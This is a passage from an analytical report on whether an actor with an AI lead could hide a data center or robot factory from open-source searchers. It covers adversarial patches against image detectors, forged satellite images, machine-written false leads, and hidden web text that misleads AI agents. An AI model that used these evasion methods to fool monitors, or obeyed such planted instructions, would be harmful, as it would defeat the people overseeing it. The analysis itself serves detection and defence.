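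| Building decoys | Land, power and activity at every fake site | Analysts watch long enough to notice that nothing much happens there |
| Falsifying records and images | Little for a document, more for each outsider who has to go along with it | Somebody compares the fake with an older or independent copy |
| Flooding observers with false leads | Almost nothing per lead | The leads don't match anything on the ground |

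*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) distinguishes deception that makes an enemy confident of the wrong answer from deception that only makes the enemy unsure. Disguise can create false confidence, whereas a flood of false leads mostly creates doubt. A leader that fears sabotage should prefer its rivals to be confident of the wrong answer, because unsure rivals keep looking.

### India's nuclear tests of 1998

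The best-known success in hiding work from satellites did not involve AI. In late 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador showed some of the evidence to Indian officials, and India did not go ahead with the test. But the warning gave Indian engineers a good idea of what the satellites could detect.

When India prepared again for nuclear tests in 1998, the engineers worked mostly at night and returned heavy vehicles to the same spots by morning, so satellite images looked much the same from day to day. They covered the shafts with netting and shaped heaps of sand to look windblown. Scientists came in army uniform under false names, and very few people knew the plan. India set off three devices on 11 May, and American intelligence agencies learned of the tests when India announced them.

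India had advantages that the leader in the running case would lack. It had dug the main shafts years earlier, so there was little left to build. Few satellites could photograph the site in detail, and the engineers could predict when each one would pass overhead. An official review later found that American analysts had assumed India's new government would not risk a test. The leader in the running case couldn't hide a 150 MW data center under a net every morning, and commercial radar satellites now take pictures at night. A leader that installs its chips in an existing building would come closest to repeating India's method.

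The 1995 warning also points to a problem for open-source analysts, because they usually publish their methods. Before ordering cooling equipment, a leader can read how Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from cooling fans.

### Patterns that fool an image model

An image classifier turns the brightness of each pixel into a score, such as how much a tile resembles a data center. The simplest kind multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results:

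Score = weight 1 × pixel 1 + weight 2 × pixel 2 + …

Someone who knows the weights can lower the score by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and brightening every pixel with a negative one. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Changing each pixel by 0.02, which a person would hardly notice, lowers the score by 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like this for the trick to work.

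Small changes to an image's pixels can make a model describe a false scene, but the attacker has to alter the image file after the satellite has taken the picture. Fu, Bai and colleagues tested this kind of attack on overhead images in *GeoThreat* (2026), without access to the models they were attacking. They used five public image models as stand-ins and changed each pixel by at most about 6% of the brightness range. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini described the false scene the researchers had chosen in 50% of cases in one set of tests and 71% in another. Two models made for satellite and aerial images did so in 71% to 75% of cases. These figures are approximate because another language model judged whether the descriptions matched the false scene. Newer models may resist better.

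The attack requires access to the image file. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an intruder in an analyst's network could probably do worse than fool a classifier. They think a more realistic case is one where one company collects images, another analyses them, and an attacker alters them in between. A trailing actor that buys pictures through a reseller and uploads them to a rented model is exposed to this kind of tampering. It can protect itself by comparing the file with the supplier's original, or by buying a picture of the same place from another supplier.

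### Printed patches on real vehicles

A physical attack puts the pattern on the object itself, so any satellite that photographs the object also captures the pattern, and analysts can't get rid of it by going back to the original image file. But the pattern has to keep working after it is printed, in sunlight, at odd angles and from a distance, which has proved much harder than altering an image file.

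The clearest success comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. With complete knowledge of the detector, they placed printed patterns on or around cars and photographed them from a balcony 40 metres up and a drone at 60 metres. The detector's confidence that a car was present fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and where the pattern was. The physical results in Woo and Lee (2026), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, are identical, so the two papers provide evidence from only one physical experiment. In Woo and Lee's new digital tests, strips on the ground around the car worked best, cutting confidence by up to 86%, but patches on the roof worked better in the real photographs.

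Hartnett and colleagues fixed patches 1.2 metres wide to a Jeep in the Californian desert and filmed it from a drone, mostly at about 120 metres. The patches had worked in digital tests but had no effect in any frame of the film. The researchers suspect that scale was the main problem. In the satellite images they used for training, each patch was 48 metres wide on the ground, 40 times the width of the printed ones. Even in a digital check, shrinking a patch by about a tenth made it ineffective.

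Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to avoid such problems by using only colours that their printer could reproduce and details coarse enough for a camera to record from above. In simulation, their pattern hid vehicles from one model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres, but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. When they put printed decals on toy vehicles, the decals did not fool the detector in any of the 21 photographs within the simulated range. This sample is too small to show that the pattern fails outside simulation, and they warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles.

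Shrestha and colleagues also found that between half and nine tenths of the pattern's apparent effect on object detectors came from simply having an object of that size on the vehicle. Tests that don't compare the pattern with an ordinary sticker can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is.

None of these physical tests used a satellite or tried to hide a building. The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels of about 0.3 metres, so a 1.2-metre patch would be four pixels wide and could hold almost no pattern, while a 300-metre factory roof would be 1,000 pixels long. The failures with vehicles are therefore weak evidence that a painted roof would fail, although its pattern would have to work at many angles and pixel sizes.

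A person who saw such a roof would wonder what it was for, but perhaps nobody would look at it. In the earlier worked example, the first detector discards all but about 9,000 of nine million tiles. If a pattern makes it discard the leader's site, no later check recovers the site. Spot checks would help little, because a random sample of 10,000 tiles has about a one in 900 chance of including the tile with the site. A separate search of thermal images would be safer, because paint does little to hide the heat from a 150 MW site.

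### What the leader knows about the model

Open-weight models protect a trailing actor from losing access, but the leader can download the same model and test disguises on it in private. Retraining the model on private images would make those tests less reliable but not useless, because a pattern that fools one model can also fool another, as Fu and colleagues showed with altered files. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle camouflage worked against detectors it was not designed for, and that detectors' confidence dropped when a projector cast the camouflage onto small model vehicles.

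*An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), by Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, lists four threats to AI analysis of satellite images. An attacker can fool a finished model, corrupt its training data, work out what that data contained, or copy the model by sending it enough queries. Corrupted training data could be a serious problem for a small group that uses free public maps to label its examples, because a leader could edit the maps. The obvious precaution is to check a sample of the labels against images, and Jingjie He's proposed defences begin with quality control of data and models.

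### Decoys and disguises in Ukraine

Deception is easier when the other side has to decide quickly. In 2023 Russia put tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed in 2024 that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that match their target against a stored image, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

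By June 2026, Russian military vehicles had appeared with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that a striped vehicle no longer looks like the pictures used to train the drone's classifier. This trick requires no knowledge of the model. But Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because the other side can retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. A trailing actor would not have thousands of pictures of disguised robot factories to train on, so the leader's disguise could last much longer.

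Decoys can be cheap too. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. A cruise missile costs far more than a wooden launcher, so such a decoy pays for itself even if it fools the enemy for only an hour. Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on an airfield, but these are easier to expose because they cast no shadow and look flat to radar.

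A leader can also fake sound. Ryan and Singer describe a Ukrainian attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Drones first dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded Ukrainian voices, and robots then attacked somewhere else. According to their summary of NATO doctrine, an enemy must be able to confirm a deception with its own sensors in the time available.

A searcher looking for a factory has months to measure a site's heat, so a fake 150 MW data center would have to give off a believable amount of heat for months. Running heaters at full power would cost about $90 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, plus the cost of the substation and cooling equipment.

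A state could afford to build decoys, but it might not want to. Russia already knew that Ukraine had rocket launchers, whereas a leader in AI wants its rivals to believe there is nothing to find. Harmless sites that look suspicious might still be worth building, if only to exhaust or embarrass the people who raise alarms.

### Fake satellite images in the Iran war

Fake satellite images are older than AI image generators. Russia used some in 2014 after a Malaysian airliner was shot down over Ukraine, according to DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026). Experts told DW that the practice had become far more widespread during the war with Iran.

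The Tehran Times, an Iranian state-linked newspaper, posted pictures of what it called an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone attack. The post got more than 950,000 views. DW found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain and that the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Buildings had changed shape in the "after" picture, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found the company's invisible watermark in that picture. Genuine satellite pictures showed that Iran had in fact damaged the base.

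Other forgers were more careless. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar still had a visible Google Gemini watermark in the corner. Another picture came from an account impersonating MizarVision. The smoke plumes in it were all at nearly the same stage, a sign that someone had copied them, and the oil tanks underneath matched a real site on Google Earth.

These forgers wanted to impress people on social media, and a leader trying to deceive specialists would take more care. On 30 July 2026, Google Earth briefly gave everyone the tools to do so, with a feature that altered satellite images according to a typed request. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda used it to add a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one. Google told critics that anyone could check for its watermark, but Korda writes that researchers quickly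 disproved this. Google withdrew the feature after a day, according to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026). Watermarks would not catch a leader anyway, because it can use its own image generator and leave them out.

Getting a forged satellite picture into the sources analysts use is much harder than making one. Giving it to a journalist, for example, doesn't change the supplier's archive. To hide a factory with forgeries, the leader would have to erase it from every picture its rivals can buy, including those from European and Chinese satellites.

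An analyst who doubts a picture can ask the supplier for the original file, which normally records when the satellite took it and from what angle. The file often includes near-infrared light as well. Healthy plants reflect this strongly and ordinary green paint does not, so a forger who covers a building with trees has to get the infrared right too. Shadows are another check:

Length of shadow = height of building ÷ tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

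When the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, a building 20 metres high casts a shadow about 24 metres long on level ground. If a picture shows a 15-metre shadow instead, then the stated height, date or time is wrong, or the picture is a fake. A good forger can do the same calculation, but has to get every shadow in the picture right.

In ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, satellite companies' executives argue that false claims are now easier to disprove because so many images are available. This is true only while the companies keep selling the images. DW reports that restrictions on sharp images during the Iran war left a gap that fakes helped to fill. A leader that can both restrict and forge images could therefore do more harm than the two tactics would separately.

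AI-generated images also make genuine pictures easier to deny. PolitiFact describes an account on X that dismissed a real photograph of crowds in Tehran, published by The New York Times, as AI-generated. A leader whose factory appears in one company's satellite picture could make the same claim, but it would be less convincing if a second company's satellite had photographed the same building.

### Machine-written false leads

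Text is easier to fake than images. The leader could have an AI system write 10,000 posts, complaints and job advertisements that hint at secret factories. If a person needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all would take 5,000 hours. If AI is good enough to cut the person's time to a minute per item, the total falls to about 170 hours, which a small group could manage.

Analysts can use a free satellite image to dismiss any lead that points to an empty field, so the leader has to attach false leads to real buildings. The leader also has to vary them, because thousands of accounts that all appeared in the same month and describe the same kind of lorry probably have a common author. Old archives help analysts, since a complaint saved three years before the flood of false leads began is unlikely to be part of it.

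A web page can also mislead an AI agent with text that a browser doesn't display but the agent reads, such as an instruction to treat a certain company as harmless. Showing the agent only what a person would see removes some of this risk, though visible text can mislead an agent too.

Flooding open sources with text makes a true lead harder to find but doesn't remove it. Analysts who start with a physical trace, such as an unexplained substation, and then look for text about that place will waste less time than those who start with the text. Flooding is most effective against leads with no physical trace, such as a rumour about what a factory makes.

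### Fog of war machines

In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) expected AI to combine all these methods in "fog of war machines", or automated deception planners. The hider would use data from its own operations to build a detailed model of its forces. The machine would then use that model to arrange decoys, fake signals and real equipment so that the enemy's data became wrong or impossible to interpret.

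Geist and Blumenthal think AI favours the hider over the searcher, mainly because the hider has complete data about itself, while the searcher has to learn from data that are noisy, incomplete and perhaps false. Software that combines data from many sensors also relies on approximations, and a hider could look for cases where these give the wrong answer. Detecting fakes requires genuine examples for comparison, which a hider can withhold. It can also add flaws to its genuine signals to make them look fake.

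They also explain why deception has not dominated warfare so far. Armies have usually planned it haphazardly, it uses resources that could go into fighting, and a deception that the enemy sees through is worse than useless. AI could improve the planning, but it is less clear that it could predict whether a deception will work, because it can test a plan only against its own model of the observers. A neighbour who might complain about dust is harder to model than a satellite's orbit.

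Their essay is an argument about what AI might do, and there is still little public evidence that such planners work. Corn writes in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* that armed forces are rapidly developing and using generative AI to produce false radar, sound and heat signatures that deceive other machines, but gives no figures for how often this succeeds. The examples are also military. Unlike a tank, which can move before anyone checks a report about it, a factory stays where it is, so observers can return with a different sensor.

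### Keeping the story consistent

A false story has to be consistent across every source that someone might check. Five sources make ten pairs that could contradict each other, and ten sources make 45. If the leader has a 95% chance of making each source fit the story, independently of the others, it has a 77% chance of making all five fit and a 60% chance of making all ten fit. False ship positions and copied serial numbers can fail because they contradict other sources.

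If AI raised the chance for each source from 95% to 99%, the leader would get all ten right 90% of the time. AI is well suited to this for documents, because it can compare every new invoice or advertisement with everything the leader has already published. But much of the evidence for a story isn't a document. Suppose the leader says that its 150 MW data center is a car-parts plant:

| Source | What a real car-parts plant would leave | Can AI fake it? |
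|---|---|---|
| Website, job advertisements and staff posts | Ordinary hiring and ordinary complaints | Yes, cheaply |
| Domestic company records | Believable sales and costs | Yes, if the leader controls the register |
| Foreign suppliers' and customers' records | Steel coming in and parts going out | Only the leader's own copies |
| Satellite images | Lorries, parked cars and changes of shift | No, but it can schedule real lorries |
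| Heat and power | Usually far less than 150 MW | No |

AI therefore makes false paperwork much easier to produce, but it helps little with staging false activity. The leader can reduce the work further by using a cover story that is mostly true. To hide a robot factory, it could run a real car-parts plant, sell the parts to real customers and assemble robots in another hall. It would then have to falsify only what happens in that hall, and an analyst who checked the plant's customers would find that they exist. An AI planner might be most useful for finding cover stories like this.

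AI could also reduce the number of people who have to know about a deception. American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarize it, calls for planning deceptions centrally, so that everyone tells the same story, and for telling as few people as possible. These aims conflict when a deception needs a large staff to write and check its false records. By the earlier rough calculation, a staff of 100 would create a risk of about 10% each year that someone leaks the secret. The leader would avoid that risk if AI did their work.

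Even a perfect planner can check a cover story only against the sources it knows about. India's engineers knew roughly which satellites would pass over Pokhran and when. A leader today would have to allow for several countries' satellites, a foreign supplier's private accounts and any passer-by with a phone, and may not learn what they have recorded until somebody publishes it.

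## Whether better AI helps the side that hides or the side that searches

The fourth premise, that the leader cannot suppress or fake its traces at an acceptable cost, depends on whether better AI helps the leader hide more than it helps trailing actors search. The leader can use AI to plan a disguise and write the paperwork for it, and trailing actors can use AI to look for the disguise and check the paperwork. Nobody has tested which side gains more in the case of a hidden factory or data center. The evidence so far is general arguments, a study of warfare and a mathematical model of secret nuclear programmes. Much also depends on the size of the AI lead, which has been measured.

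### How far behind good-enough AI is

A trailing actor with enough chips can always use the best open-weight model. Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the closed model's. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

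*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures from a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows between releases, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

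Open-weight models are further behind in some skills that a searcher needs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If scores rose steadily, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

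Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in cyber skills. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Open-source analysts don't hack anyone, but they need cyber skills to keep the leader from breaking into their archives and altering the images.

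The same lag in months can correspond to a small or a large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by how long a task a model can complete. The length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about three times as long.

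These figures compare publicly available models, and the leader may have better ones. Epoch AI notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. If a leader used a new model in secret for six months before releasing it, a four-month gap would become a ten-month gap.

### Traces that AI cannot remove

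However good the leader's AI is, it cannot stop a 150 MW data center from giving off heat or build a factory without land and materials. This is the main reason to expect that searchers can keep up with a leader that has better AI.

But AI can make the traces smaller, for instance by designing more efficient chips. Satellite searches become unreliable for sites below roughly 10 MW. To fit 100,000 H100-equivalents into a site of that size, the leader would need 10,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the pace Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site, reaching that ratio would take about five years from now. By then, 100,000 H100-equivalents would be a much smaller share of the world's computing capacity and probably less useful to the leader.

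The robot factory's traces are hard to shrink, but they may not look unusual. If a robot weighs 70 kg, a factory that makes a million a year has to take in at least 70,000 tonnes of material, however good its AI is. That is about ten 20-tonne lorry loads a day, which is ordinary traffic for a large car-parts plant.

The leader's better AI is therefore more useful for hiding what a large site is for than for keeping the site out of sight.

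### When a better model sees nothing more

A trailing actor may not need the best AI to read satellite images. If an older program already recognizes 99% of large cooling towers, a perfect one can find only the remaining 1%. And neither side's model can count fans that are smaller than a pixel, because the image doesn't contain that information. For such tasks, a searcher whose AI is several months out of date loses almost nothing.

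But this limit also means that once searchers' image programs are as good as the pictures allow, better AI no longer helps them with that task. The leader, meanwhile, may keep getting better at choosing cover businesses and planning deliveries. Searchers would then need sharper pictures or new kinds of sensor, which take years to build and launch.

Some searching tasks have not reached such a limit. General models still fail many visual questions that people find easy, and the rapid rise in the IKEA scores suggests that their spatial reasoning is improving quickly. Investigating a chain of front companies takes long, careful work with documents, which a better model would probably do better. A searcher with older AI might therefore find the leader's building as easily as anyone but take longer to discover who owns it.

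Even a program that recognizes ordinary targets very well may be easy to fool. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* says that AI finds things in a cluttered background better and much faster than people do, but that this ability "lack[s] robustness". It predicts that the main military use of AI in the short to medium term will be to "find and fool". The tests of printed patches on vehicles show that fooling a program in the real world can be difficult, but the leader has a strong reason to keep trying.

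### Old pictures and newer AI

In two years, a better model may find something in a satellite image that reveals nothing today. Searchers can run each new model on the images they already have, so the leader has to hide its construction site from future AI as well as today's.

If open-weight models are four months behind the leader's AI, the leader can test a disguise today against the kind of AI that searchers will have in four months. But if the factory takes two years to build, searchers will be able to examine pictures of its first foundations with AI 20 months more advanced than anything the leader could have used to test its plan when construction began. The leader can change the plan as its AI improves, but it can't change what satellites have already photographed.

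Searching an archive again helps only if a satellite took a sharp enough picture at the right time and searchers can still get that picture. Since suppliers can close their archives, as Planet did in 2026, a trailing actor should download the free European images every few days and keep them. It could then use a later model to work out from those images when construction began.

The discovery may also come too late for rivals to act on it. If searching the archive takes AI that will not exist for three years, and the leader needs two years to turn its lead into power, rivals will not find the evidence until at least a year after the leader has finished.

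### Many searchers and one leader

Searchers also outnumber the leader. Many universities, newsrooms, companies and governments might look for the site, and it stays secret only if none of them finds it.

Suppose 50 groups are searching and each has a 2% chance of finding the site in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will find it that year. But many of these groups would use the same satellite images and the same few open-weight models. If that makes them equivalent to only five independent groups, the chance falls to about 10%. A group that trains its own models or buys images from a less popular supplier would therefore raise the chance more than another group with the usual tools.

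More searchers also make more mistakes. If each of 50 groups accuses one innocent site a year, a correct report is mixed in with 50 false ones. Better AI could help groups check one another's reports, unless it makes the same mistake that led to the accusation.

The leader also has an advantage, because it chooses where to build and needs only one good site, while a searcher has to cover millions of square kilometres. The leader's AI could compare thousands of old factories and mines by distance from neighbours, power supply and nearby businesses, and choose the one where the buildout would look most ordinary.

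### Practising on copies of the searchers' models

Better AI would let the leader test disguises on a very large scale, using its own copies of open-weight models. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 fools a certain model. If the leader's AI generates 100,000 designs and shows simulated pictures of them to its own copy of that model, about ten should fool it, and the searchers would never learn about the failures.

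The ten successful designs may work only because of peculiarities of that one model. Suppose each has a one-in-three chance of also getting past a second model, which a searcher has trained privately and the leader cannot copy. About three of the ten would then get past both models, but the leader cannot tell which three, so whichever design it builds will probably fail against the second model. A small group could therefore gain a good deal of protection by keeping one of its models private, even if that model is no better than the public one.

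At least one country is preparing to deceive its opponents' AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that the Chinese military teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors. It also teaches them to feed false data to an enemy's AI, overload it with noise, and notice when their own AI is wrong. These skills might carry over to hiding a factory, but the training is only evidence of effort and doesn't show that the deception works.

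### Planning around sensors

The leader could also use AI to schedule its activity around satellite passes. It could move conspicuous equipment between passes or stop its chips whenever a thermal satellite comes over. If the chips had to stop for an hour during each of four daily passes, the leader would lose a sixth of its computing capacity, which it might well accept.

Timing activity around satellite passes has limits as a way to hide. Outsiders can calculate a satellite's orbit but usually don't know where the operator will point the camera. Warm water and concrete take time to cool, so a one-hour shutdown may not hide the heat. Electricity use that drops each time a thermal satellite passes would also look very strange to anyone with access to power records. And while the leader can schedule a delivery between two passes, a factory would still be there at the next one.

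AI may help the leader more by shortening the time it has to hide. Suppose searchers have a 2% chance of discovering the project in any given month. Over two years of construction, the chance of discovery is 38%. If AI planners and robot builders cut construction to one year, the chance falls to 22%. But a faster project would probably be easier to notice in any given month, because the same deliveries and workers would arrive in half the time.

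### RAND's case for the hider

RAND's January report on four contests in war (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) compares hiding with finding more directly than any other military study, and its findings favour the hider. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report predicts that "fog of war machines" will move forces while satellites are out of range and sometimes deliberately reveal real forces to add to the confusion.

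Part of the argument is that combining data from several sensors is computationally hard, because a searcher has to work out which reports refer to the same object. Ten vehicles in one picture can be paired with ten in the next in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty with twenty in more than two quintillion. Good shortcuts exist for two pictures, but with many sensors the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to solve every large case quickly. The hider can make the problem larger with cheap decoys. The RAND report adds that even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it doesn't have.

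Most of this difficulty disappears when the target is a factory. Unlike a tank, a building stays at the same coordinates, so searchers know which pictures show the same one. The difficulty remains for business records, where a searcher may have to decide which of thousands of invoices, names and addresses belong to one hidden buyer. RAND's reasoning suggests that a leader would do better to hide behind front companies than to try to mislead people searching satellite images.

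The RAND report is also about fighting a capable rival, where a commander may have to act on intelligence before anyone can check it. The side with the AI lead would have to keep up its deception through years of peacetime construction.

The other three contests matter here too, especially quantity versus quality. The RAND report uses Lanchester's square law, a simple combat model in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. Three hundred aircraft, each nine times as good as an opponent's, have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000, but the opponent's 950 cheaper aircraft win with a strength of 950² = 902,500. According to the report, AI should make such large forces affordable because robotic aircraft need no pilots, training flights or life support.

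If that is right, a leader that wants military power must build a great many machines, which takes large factories. AI might then make an army easier to hide on the battlefield but make the industry that builds it more visible. The report predicts that military command will continue to combine central goals with local decisions. It also says AI could eventually help defenders in cyber conflict by producing code with fewer flaws. As MIT SSP quotes it, the report recommends that American forces use AI for "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

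Other military writers have expected AI to increase confusion, but they are not all independent. Edward Geist, one of the seven RAND authors, also co-wrote the 2019 essay that introduced fog of war machines. Hughes, an American pilot, independently reaches a similar conclusion in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020), and thinks better data and engineering will prevent some attempts to fool AI but never all of them. Part of the argument is that faster weapons will force people to approve a machine's judgment without thinking, but a searcher with months to investigate is under much less pressure.

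### A model of concealment against detection

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) mathematically models the contest between states that try to build nuclear weapons in secret and others who try to detect them. P measures how well technology helps a state build the weapons undetected, and D measures how well others can detect the attempt. The model starts in 2025 with P at 20 and D at 50, so the gap, P − D, is −30, and the searchers are ahead.

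The scores have no physical unit. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect the common view that detection now has a clear advantage. They describe the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast.

Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve:

P after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here e is about 2.718 and g is the growth rate. P rises quickly at first, then more slowly as it approaches 120, which represents the limits set by materials and physics. Detection improves in only two jumps, by 5 points after three years and by 4 after seven. Allison and Herzog reason that companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, while governments have usually upgraded their detection systems after a crisis.

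The gap determines the chance that others detect an attempt:

Chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.10 is a floor, because even the best-hidden project has some chance of being exposed. The result changes sharply when the two sides are nearly equal:

| P − D | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| −10 (searchers ahead) | 98% |
| −5 | 89% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +5 | 21% |
| +10 (hiders ahead) | 12% |

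This is the paper's equation 5. Equation 2 and the appendix have the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved. The opposite sign appears to be a slip, since equation 5 reproduces the published results to within about 0.01.

Finally, Allison and Herzog assume that states start one secret programme every 20 years on average. They then calculate the average number of attempts that would go undetected in ten years at three speeds of AI progress. They repeat the calculation with a large investment in detection, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points after one, three and six years and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap.

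| | Slow AI progress (g = 0.23) | Medium (g = 0.33) | Fast (g = 1.19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in which concealment is meant to double | 3 years | 25 months | 7 months |
| Undetected attempts, ordinary detection | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Undetected attempts, large investment | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

An average of 0.40 undetected attempts means about a 33% chance of at least one. Investing in detection works very well if AI progress is slow but hardly at all if it is fast. If states also become more likely to start a programme once they think they can hide it, the average under fast progress rises from 0.40 to 1.44, or to 0.90 with the investment. Allison and Herzog conclude that, if AI progresses that quickly, limiting the spread of dangerous AI and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb would help more than better detectors.

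They also find that, when concealment is improving quickly, upgrading two years earlier helps more than doubling the size of the upgrade. A trailing actor that expects rapid AI progress should therefore start collecting images and company records now, even with mediocre tools.

### What happens if detection improves too

The results depend heavily on the assumption that only concealment improves steadily with AI. Treaty inspectors may have to wait years for governments to approve a new tool, but a newsroom can use a new open-weight model the day it comes out. Allison and Herzog base their slow growth rate partly on the spread of commercial satellite imagery, which mainly helps searchers.

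The next table uses their formulas to show how long concealment takes to overtake detection under different assumptions. Allison and Herzog also report the 6.3 years, but the other figures are new calculations. In the last two rows, D also follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120, but starts from 50.

| How detection improves | Slow AI progress | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary upgrades | 6.3 years | 4.4 years | 13 months |
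| Large investment | 10.3 years | 7.2 years | 17 months |
| Steadily, at half the growth rate of concealment | 11.1 years | 7.7 years | 26 months |
| Steadily, at the same growth rate | Never | Never | Never |

If searchers improve as fast as hiders, and both improve at the slow rate, searchers score about 105 after ten years and hiders score 80. The expected number of undetected attempts is then close to zero. At the fast rate, searchers still stay ahead, but both sides soon approach the ceiling of 120. The searchers' lead shrinks from 37 points after one year to about 1 after five, and the chance of detection falls to about 65%. The expected number of undetected attempts in ten years is about 0.13, a third of the published 0.40.

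The large investment also looks less secure when the calculation continues past ten years. At the slow rate, Allison and Herzog correctly find 0.00 undetected attempts for the decade they study. But concealment overtakes detection about four months after that decade ends, because concealment keeps improving while the model includes no further upgrades after the sixth year.

The ceiling of 120 on the concealment score is just as important. Allison and Herzog test ceilings from 100 to 140, but detection in their scenarios reaches only 59 with ordinary upgrades and 82 with the large investment. They therefore assume that concealment will eventually win unless detection keeps improving. Whether this is true of a 150 MW data center is the point in dispute. If heat and power supply keep the leader's concealment score from rising above 50, searchers stay ahead without any upgrades, however good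 the leader's AI becomes.

### Applying the model to the leader's factory

Several parts of the nuclear model fit a robot factory poorly. Much of the growth in P comes from AI that replaces scarce weapons experts, and from tools such as 3D printing that reduce the need for conspicuous plants. The final assembly of a nuclear weapon can happen in a small laboratory, but a factory that makes a million robots a year needs a large building, so concealment should improve more slowly for the factory than for a bomb.

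The model also gives others one chance to detect each attempt. A factory takes years to build, so a small yearly chance of detection can add up. If the 10% floor applied independently in each of five years, the total chance of detection would be 41%. If a disguise that worked in the first year tended to keep working, the total would stay much closer to 10%.

The starting score for detection, however, is probably too high for open-source searchers. Allison and Herzog's score of 50 reflects a world where international inspectors visit nuclear sites and intelligence agencies share what they find. Open-source searchers have no comparable access to robot factories.

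This lower starting point could reverse the result. Concealment takes 5.5 years to climb from 20 to 50 at the slow rate and 13 months at the fast one, so searchers who start at 50 have that much of a head start. Suppose AI helps both sides equally but searchers get each new model seven months after the leader, roughly the lag in visual reasoning. At the fast rate, searchers would still be about six months ahead. If open sources alone are worth only 30 points, the head start is 2.2 years at the slow rate but only about five months at the fast one, so the seven-month lag would put the leader ahead.

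Nobody knows whether the right starting score is closer to 30 or to 50, and it probably differs for each part of the buildout. A single undisguised 150 MW data center gives off enough heat and uses enough heavy equipment that 50 is plausible. The robot factory can pass for a car-parts plant, so its score is probably closer to 30. If so, a lead of a few months alone is unlikely to hide the data center, but it might keep outsiders from learning what the factory makes.

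## Whether a warning comes in time and is believed

Warning time is the interval between the moment outsiders detect a hidden buildout and the moment it gives its owner a decisive advantage. The fifth premise requires this interval to be long enough to act in. Some of it goes on checking the evidence, convincing other people and deciding what to do:

Usable warning = time until decisive advantage − time until someone identifies the site − time to check, persuade and respond

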